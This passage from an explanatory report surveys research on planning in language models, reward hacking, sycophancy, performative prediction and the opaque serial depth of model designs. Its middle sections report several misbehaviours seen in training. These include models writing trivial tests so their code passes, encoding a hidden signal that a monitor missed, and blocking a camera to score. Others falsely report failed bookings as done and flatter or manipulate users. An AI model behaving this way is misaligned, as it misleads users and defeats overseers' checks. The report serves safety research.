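This success rate measures how well the model writes toward a goal that researchers have supplied, not how often it sets one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are ones where it worked.

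### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested for shorter-range planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models. A typical prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The test used 458 such descriptions, of which 105 required "an". All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, never wrote "an", and the 4-billion and 8-billion models did so only sometimes. Only models with 14 billion weights or more succeeded consistently.

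The smaller models can fail even when they compute the right answer. In a similar task, the model is given a prompt in which there were 5 dogs but 4 went away, and it has to continue from "Now there". Small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they had computed the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word that were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero made models less likely to write "an" where they had previously got it right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where models had failed, even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, while boosting random features didn't help. Zeroing or boosting the planned-word features had little effect when the answer was "a", presumably because "a" is so common that the model writes it by default.

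A less interesting explanation is that a feature for "accountant" directly favors "an" because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the planned word seems to act largely through intermediate features that promote one article or the other. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that is less plausible for "is 1 dog". Either way, the plan covers only the next two words.

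### Couplets in open models

Couplets require a longer plan, and the Qwen-3 models mostly improvised them. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it typically began the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of a line then caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models by replacing the sound features at the end of the first line. They then checked whether the rest of the second line had adapted to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the altered one, and had the model complete both while they kept steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered line led up to it no better than the original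 did.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method, which they applied to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over first lines that share one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference to a single token:

$$s=1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{new}}-\bar{x}_{\text{old}}\big).$$

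Steering Gemma 2 9B from an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme changed the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues hid the first line, deleted the last word of the second and had the model fill it in. In every model tested, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than expected by chance. The models recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as well as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

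A difference between the two tests could explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which may have determined the last word regardless of the second line's content. The other test hid the first line, so only the second line could provide clues to the last word. But those clues may lie in the last few words, as "in a golden" suggests "light", so the result could occur without a plan for the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features for planning short phrases, such as "in the night", in the 14-billion-parameter model.

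Maar and colleagues usually had to steer on the last word of the first line, which leaves it unclear when the model chooses its rhyme. Changing the activations on "fright" is much like changing the word itself, and a model that improvises would also use that word when it needed a rhyme. A rhyme stored at the line break is better evidence of planning because it is ready before the second line begins. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested both positions in three families of models. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, especially in larger models. They then swapped in activations from a first line with a different rhyme and measured how often the second line used the new rhyme.

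| Model | Last word swapped | Line break swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Five of its attention heads account for most of the effect by copying the rhyme from the last word to the line break. In the other two models, a probe could find the information there, but swapping it made almost no difference, much as with the animals in the stories. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma and the others is too large to be chance. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

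### Does planning grow with scale?

The studies agree that larger models generally show more signs of planning, but they disagree about where it starts.

| Study | Evidence tested | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Preparing information for later tokens | Increases up to 2.8 billion weights, the largest tested |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering a rhyme or answer changes earlier words | Present at 1 billion, generally stronger in larger models |
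| Hanna and Ameisen | Correct "an" before a planned noun | Consistent from 14 billion |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Preparing a line of verse for its rhyme | Little sign of it at 14 billion |
| Ma and Rui | Using a rhyme stored at the line break | Only in Gemma-3-27B, and not in a 70-billion model |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how strict the tests are. Maar and colleagues also steered the answers to simple questions, for example from "an eye" to "a heart", and the proportion of "a" to "an" shifted in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen counted how often models wrote the wrong article. A model with a weak planning mechanism can pass Maar and colleagues' test and still write the wrong article most of the time. Hanna and Ameisen's boosting experiment supports this explanation, because the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models already had planning features that were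 too weak to determine the answer.

Gemma 2 9B used the line break but the larger Llama-3.1-70B didn't, so size isn't the only thing that matters. Training probably matters too. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally planned more than the base versions of the same models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could add pressure to plan. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", just as Bachmann and Nagarajan's models got the correct earlier nodes. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own output, so it has to continue from its mistakes.

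The plans also seem to become more specific. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, they changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Those models appear to plan a sound more reliably than a word, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for the word "rabbit" itself.

### Questions that take several steps

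A plan with several steps also depends on intermediate results. To test whether models can work these out internally, researchers ask *multi-hop* questions, in which the answer to one part is needed for the next, without letting the models write out their reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and then helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although a direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed.

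High scores are hard to interpret when a model can reach the answer by association. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without working out the year or who hosted the Games. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

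Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking questions that combine them. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combined facts reliably if the second step resembled ones they had practiced in training, but otherwise failed, even when they knew both facts separately. A looped architecture helped, once the researchers had aligned the way different layers represent information. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses problems of up to four steps to question whether models take the steps in order through the layers.

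More recent commercial models do better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). All the models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

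Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so this ability doesn't improve with every release. Over a wider range of tasks, however, Redwood Research finds a clear upward trend. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solves about half of the problems that take people about three minutes, and the length of problems that models can solve at this rate has doubled roughly every 373 days. The doubling time is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, models will reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

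Models' answers to multi-hop questions show that they can carry out a few dependent steps in a single pass on natural text, as they did on artificial graphs. Answering such questions isn't planning in itself, because the question determines each step and the model has no actions to compare.

### From a line of verse to a strategy

These experiments show that language models can plan for a word, and that some can also plan the line that leads up to it. They don't show a model forming a strategy with many contingencies in one pass. A couplet has one goal, and nothing happens between the first line and the rhyme that could force a change of plan. A scheme to mislead an overseer would need different continuations depending on what the overseer asked or checked. The closest example in the experiments is the pair "rabbit" and "habit", which are alternative endings rather than responses to different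 events.

A model that can plan rhymes can't necessarily plan other things. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry a rhyme forward contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning noticeably reduces training error. If so, a model could plan some harmful answers well and others not at all, depending on what it was trained on.

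A single hidden goal can shape a long piece of a model's writing. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote a chain of reasoning that justified it. The model had apparently settled on the answer before it wrote the argument. It could do this without planning every sentence in advance, because on each new pass it could read the text so far and continue toward the same conclusion.

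None of these studies tested for contingent plans, and the models whose internals they examined are small or old by current standards. Signs of planning generally increased with model size, so the lack of evidence for contingent plans is only weak evidence that the largest models don't make them.

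## Strategic behaviour learned in training without planning at run time

A network that can plan only a step or two in a single pass could still behave strategically if it learned the strategy in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a network tries actions, and training adjusts its weights to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. This is a search over behaviors, and any strategy it finds is amortized in Millidge's sense.

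### A vague answer that pays off later

Suppose a company trains a customer support program with rewards. A full answer to a question earns 1 point and ends the conversation. A vague answer earns nothing at first, but the customer writes back, gets the missing details and leaves a grateful rating worth 3 points. The program therefore earns more by giving vague answers, even though the company wants full ones.

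Let the network have a single adjustable number, $s$, which sets the probability of a vague answer:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The expected total reward is $(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot 3=1+2p$, and its slope with respect to $s$ is $2p(1-p)$. The slope is always positive, so every update makes vague answers more likely. If training counted only the reward for the first answer, the expected reward would be $1-p$ and the slope would be $-p(1-p)$. The table shows how often the network gives vague answers if it starts at 50% and each update moves $s$ by the full slope.

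| Updates | Later reward counts | Only the immediate reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 44% |
| 5 | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | 94% | 13% |

Nothing in this network represents the customer's second message. It would learn the same habit if the rating came a thousand messages later. Real training, however, estimates the slope from sampled conversations, and long delays make those estimates noisier. So the number of layers in a network doesn't limit how late the benefits of its actions can arrive.

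However, the network has to produce the whole sequence by chance during training. If the rating also depends on a second action that the network takes with probability $q$, a vague answer gets an average rating of only $3q$, and training favors it only if $q$ is above one-third. A more severe version of this problem stopped language models from discovering long searches on star graphs.

### Reward hacks that take several steps

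*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied *multi-step* reward hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. Their remedy is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase all the rewards that come after it. MONA trains the action at step $i$ to increase only

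$$r^I_i+r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out.

Two of the three environments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model and gave both training methods the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether they also used the reward for the second step to train the first step.

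In the coding environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which it had to get past its own tests. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs passed them while doing badly on tests it hadn't seen. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the unseen ones. The prompts told the model not to write any reasoning, so it had no chain of thought in which to work out the strategy. (It still wrote its tests over many forward passes.)

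In the second environment, the model judged invented loan applications. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, under a monitor that penalized any mention of it, and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Ordinary training taught the model to describe the same finances more doubtfully for one nationality than for the other, and to use that tone in its decision. The monitor almost never flagged these rewrites. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed about the same.

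Training seems to have produced this code in stages, first a version that needed little coordination between the two steps and later a better one that needed more. A strategy can therefore develop from a part that already works, which makes it easier to discover than the all-or-nothing example with $q$ suggests.

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, where the agent should push only one into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score with both. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's behavior by value iteration, a backward calculation for Markov decision processes, and stored it as a table. During play, the agent only looks up an action for its current position, yet under ordinary training it blocks the camera several moves before it benefits. This is the clearest evidence that a multi-step strategy doesn't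 require planning at run time, though the environment is tiny.

A small neural network learned the same trick. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that the network hacked the reward in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA.

MONA depends heavily on how the overseer forms its approval. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The hidden signal came back because approval again depended on outcomes. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained one and saw no hacking, but the best version did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. Heath's training runs were very short, so the agents may not have learned enough to hack or to do the intended task.

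Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. It also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear.

### Training on what users like

Flattery of that kind, or *sycophancy*, is a more immediate concern for tools and oracles, because it requires only that someone read the system's answer. In an early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. The model was well behaved at first, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged users in harmful habits and agreed with extreme political views. In one setting, where a booking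 tool always failed, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations responsive to this kind of manipulation. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

The model had no chain of thought during training. When the researchers later let it write out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, but this model clearly learned the behavior before it wrote any justification for it. The experiments provide little evidence about longer schemes, because training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't make the model more harmful.

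A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

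OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Three days after the rollout finished, OpenAI began returning users to the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

These answers caused trouble without any agent loop, and a flattering reply doesn't take much planning. Reinforcement learning may not be the source of the tendency either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. It also notes that people's preference ratings reward agreement with the user, so training on those ratings would strengthen the habit whichever stage it began in.

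In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for empty flattery. But by Farquhar and colleagues' argument, rewards that depend on how users feel weeks later could also reinforce slower ways of influencing them.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Rewarding an oracle that only makes predictions for accuracy instead of approval may not avoid this problem, because people act on predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term *performative prediction* for cases where making a prediction can change reality, causing the prediction to fail or come true.

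People sometimes follow a prediction without a good reason. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly made a choice while an AI predicted what they would do. The predictions followed preset policies and never adapted to the players. The players' choices still diverged depending on which policy they faced, which made the predictions more accurate.

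Developers usually reward forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, under which an honest forecast gets the best expected score. For example, the logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate the problem with a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces probability $p$, readers react, and the real probability becomes

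$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The forecast is accurate at 10%, 60% and 90%, where $f(p)=p$. Working out the expected logarithmic scores shows which forecasts pay best.

| Announced probability | Actual probability afterward | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.252 |

Forecasting a 97% chance of a bank run scores highest because it makes a run almost certain, and nearly certain events are easier to predict. The forecast is still slightly wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never accurate.

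An oracle could find the 97% forecast by comparing the effects of possible answers, which would take some search at run time. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this as one of several ways manipulation could arise. Others need no search inside the network, such as when developers or markets select the forecasters that have scored best.

Even ordinary retraining can lead to a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose the newspaper regularly retrains its AI to match how often runs followed its last forecast, so that a forecast of $p$ is followed by one of $f(p)$. A forecast that starts at 50% falls toward 10%, while one that starts at 70% rises toward 90%. The final forecast is accurate, and the network never modelled its own influence, but the starting forecast determined whether the bank would probably survive.

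A forecaster can still steer the user when asked for a separate prediction about each possible action instead of one overall prediction. In Hudson's example, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is −0.69 if the user takes the first action and −0.56 if the user takes the second. The forecaster therefore gains by understating the first action's chances so that the user picks the second. Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and score each relative to the other. A more predictable outcome then helps both equally, so neither gains from steering the user.

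### Rewards for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to break the link between influence and reward directly. Their *counterfactual oracle* occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone, in what they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the event and scores the answer. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets nothing. Its reward for giving answer $o$ about a quantity $F$ is

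$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule and $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the prediction, so training has no reason to reinforce an answer for its effect on readers.

They tested the idea on a network with one hidden layer that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict unpublished profits almost perfectly, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6 without a prediction, the network would predict 6, and the company would then earn 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

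Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, one where nobody reads it. This matters a great deal to a founder who asks whether investors will back her company and then shows them the answer. It matters less for warnings, because someone who asks about a future disaster wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and hopes that people will read the answer and prevent the disaster.

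The automatic system must be able to check the answer, so an oracle can't learn to predict whether a treatment works unless someone tries the treatment after an erasure. People also must not put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first could then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) offers a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. That design assumes an explicit planning step, which a single-pass network doesn't have.

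Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. They insist that its reward cover only one question at a time, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. MONA imposes much the same restriction.

More recent proposals are meant to keep the effects of answers out of training altogether. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal safety argument for the predictor in LawZero's Scientist AI. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never select a version because of what its answers led to. The predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing an answer. If several answers would each come true if published, an outer program chooses among them by rules that people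 can inspect.

Heitzig proposes removing even that choice by having the oracle report the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct however a reader narrows it down.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a harmful strategy requires many coordinated errors, and that predictors that make them are extremely rare, so training is unlikely to find one unless some signal points toward it. They prove that the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by how much training might increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small but don't measure them for a real network. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or harms that the training data don't reveal.

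### Can a learned strategy get around a new obstacle?

A strategy learned in training may fail when the environment changes. The table in the camera game has an action for every position, but if someone moved the camera after training, the agent would keep blocking the old line of sight. An agent that searched at run time could work out where to put the box to block the new one.

Williams and colleagues tried to fix the booking assistant by using another model to filter harmful conversations out of its training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by bringing up the weather. The assistant needed training with the filter in place to find this way around it.

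However, the same study found that harmful behavior learned in training carried over to related tasks and often to quite different kinds of conversation. A network that has learned many tactics and can look a step or two ahead might cope with many obstacles that were absent from its training. Researchers could test this directly by training a model until it exploits one loophole, closing that loophole, opening another and checking whether the model finds the new one without further training.

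Developers can also change the rewards, as Farquhar and colleagues did by preventing later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. But removing an incentive doesn't immediately remove what a network has already learned from it. In Hudson's toy experiments, scoring forecasters against each other removed learned manipulation faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that correcting a reward works only if someone notices the problem, can fix it without breaking something else, and can replace the system before serious harm occurs. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, but only after releasing the update. The loan model's hidden signal would have been harder to catch, since its monitor detected no problem.

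Changing the rewards and retraining is itself a loop. If developers train each version of a chat model on reactions to the last one, the whole system acts, observes the results and adjusts over weeks or months. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Removing the agent loop from the finished model doesn't remove this slower loop, which continues as long as the effects of the model's answers feed back into training.

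## Serial depth of current models and of looped or latent-reasoning designs

A strategy stored in the weights needs little calculation at run time, but anything new that a model works out before it writes a word has to fit within the chain of operations its design allows. In 2026, two research groups published ways to measure the length of that chain from a network's design, without needing a trained copy.

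### Counting operations instead of layers

The obvious measure is the number of layers, but designers don't agree on what counts as one. Attention takes more steps in sequence than a simple weighted sum does, and some people would count the normalization steps separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore break the calculation into small gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a fixed function to one number. The depth of a network $f_\theta$ is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

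$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \text{length}(P).$$

Here $P$ is a path from an input to an output, and $C$ is a circuit whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights.

*Opaque* serial depth is the greatest serial depth between one readable point, such as the prompt or a written token, and the next. A long chain of thought adds almost nothing to it because each written token is a readable point.

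The shallowest circuit for a large network is very hard to find, but any circuit that does the same calculation gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products (two steps, because it can add them in pairs and then add the two sums) and replaces negatives with zero (one step). The output unit needs one step to multiply and two to add. The total is

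$$2+4+3=9.$$

Doubling each hidden layer to eight units would add one step to each of the two sums, raising the depth from 9 to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four units instead would raise the depth to 13.

The same method gives much larger numbers for Gemma 3, Google's family of open language models. The smallest model has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole context and each have a depth of 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in a token and scoring the possible next ones adds 48, for a total of 4,490.

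| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the context length affects depth even less, adding 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest.

These are arithmetic steps, so a depth of 11,662 allows far fewer than 11,662 planning steps. Looking up one link in a graph takes at least one attention operation, which is 71 arithmetic steps in most layers of the smallest Gemma. Even at one look-up per layer, a 62-layer model would have enough depth for far more than the seven planning steps that GPT-5.4 managed on Xu and colleagues' star graphs. This fits their finding that extra layers didn't help their small transformer discover a deeper search.

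Counting depth by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that finds a bound in seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand counts. In a *mixture-of-experts* transformer, each token uses only some of the weights in each layer. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for one such model, with 11 billion of its 91 billion weights active, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less depth than ordinary ones, but part of the difference here arises because the first model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48.

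### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at a given point, or asking whether training pushed that content to resemble human writing.

Nathan Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research turned the second idea into a fixed rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A point is readable if it meets three conditions:

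- The model learned to produce human material there, such as text, code or images, in *pretraining*, the first stage of training.
- Its outputs still come from that original vocabulary, with no new symbols or hidden states added.
- Developers haven't changed the model to treat those outputs as some other kind of data.

Without the third condition, a developer could meet the others by having one network translate hidden states into long passages of text and another translate them back. The text might look readable but serve only as a code for the hidden states.

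Ordinary later training doesn't change a model's opaque depth, even if it garbles the chain of thought. A company can therefore calculate the depth before training the model, but a model with low opaque depth could still have reasoning that nobody can follow. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the chain of thought to stay legible but decided against it, with some hesitation, because developers might then train it to look clean, which could make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning.

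The two groups disagree about whether reasoning is readable when a model passes on a weighted mixture of possible next tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would call the mixture readable, since it consists of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such mixtures in pretraining. Over 1,000 steps of reasoning, counting the mixture as readable or not changes the serial depth by a factor of about 1,000.

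Training a model to skip its written steps, as Deng and colleagues did with multiplication, leaves both measures unchanged, because the network has the same number of layers and has only learned to do more with them.

### A formula for ordinary transformers

Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Take a unit that computes $\max(0,\,a_1w_1+a_2w_2)$ from two activations and two fixed weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count three steps (multiply, add, replace negatives), while Sheffield and colleagues count one. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per token and a context of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

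$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from sums, because adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Most of the long sums in a layer run over the width of the network, and attention also sums over the context.

For a network with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (which is $2^{13}$) and a context of 131,072 tokens ($2^{17}$), the depth is

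$$60\,(4\cdot 13+17+17)=60\cdot 86=5{,}160.$$

Running the network's 60 layers four times before it produces each token quadruples the depth to 20,640. Doubling the width instead would add only 240, and doubling the context would add 60.

Figures from the two papers are not comparable, because Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 by the first method and 1,954 by the second. The formula gives 1,976, a good approximation here. The 60-layer network's 5,160 looks close to Gemma 3 1B's 4,490, although the network is more than twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

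### Slow growth in open models

Depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sheffield and colleagues found that it rises roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. They combine this with the standard advice for training, under which active weights grow as the square root of training computation $C$. Depth should then grow as

$$\big(C^{1/2}\big)^{1/4}=C^{1/8}.$$

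Training computation for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, depth would grow by a factor of $5^{1/8}\approx 1.22$ a year and double every three to four years. This extrapolates from a loose historical pattern, and Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that adding depth somewhat faster may be worthwhile.

Among open models that write out a chain of thought, they found none with a serial depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Developers have mostly obtained longer calculations by letting models write more.

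Kimi-K3 is an exception to the slow growth, though its serial depth is also below 17,000. Some of its layers replace ordinary attention with a running state that each new token updates. The updates have a regular form, so a circuit can combine many of them in parallel, much as path doubling combines short jumps into long ones. This makes the model deeper than an ordinary transformer of the same size, but much shallower than if it needed one serial step per token. Sheffield and colleagues find this depth somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

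DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has an unusually high serial depth, because each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each run has a depth of 100, which adds up to 12,200. The procedure has no learned weights and couldn't hold a plan, so Sheffield and colleagues regard this high count as a flaw in their measure. Two models with equal depth may therefore differ greatly in how much useful serial calculation they can do.

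### Running the same layers again

Looping can increase depth much faster than the historical trend. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, explained several looped designs in a September 2026 article. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released that July, sends each token through its 22 layers twice, for a total of 44. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

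Storing each layer's weights only once saves memory, but a second pass takes as much computation as a second set of layers would. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass helped a little but wasn't worth the slower and less stable training. Raschka also describes a larger comparison, *SMELT* (2026), in which models that repeated the middle half of their layers reached the same error with about 7% to 18% less training computation. This saving gives developers a real but moderate incentive to loop.

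Some looped models have no fixed depth. Geiping and colleagues trained one in 2025 with two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers, and varied the number of loops at random during training. Whoever runs the model can choose the number. With 8 loops a token crosses 36 layers, and with 64 loops it crosses

$$2+64\cdot 4+2=260.$$

Raschka notes that performance on a test of common sense mostly leveled off after about eight loops, while math and programming problems benefited from more. An operator could therefore test such a model at one depth and later run it at another without retraining. Sheffield and colleagues think the greatest depth used in practice is the most important figure to track, but that the greatest depth at which a model still works well could also be informative.

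Looping seems to help with calculation more than with memory. Raschka summarizes experiments from *Beyond Parameters* (2025) in which reusing layers barely changed how much information a network could store but improved its performance on multi-step math problems. Since the number of weights stayed the same, the gain probably came from extra steps at run time rather than from more stored answers. If this holds for planning, loops would add steps that a model needs to search within a single pass.

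Developers may also be able to inspect a looped model's state between loops. A model trained to stop after different numbers of loops should have a usable state after each one. Developers could decode that state into a token, as researchers have done with the layers of a chess network using the logit lens. However, a series of next-token guesses would reveal much less than a written argument.

### Hidden states that bypass the text

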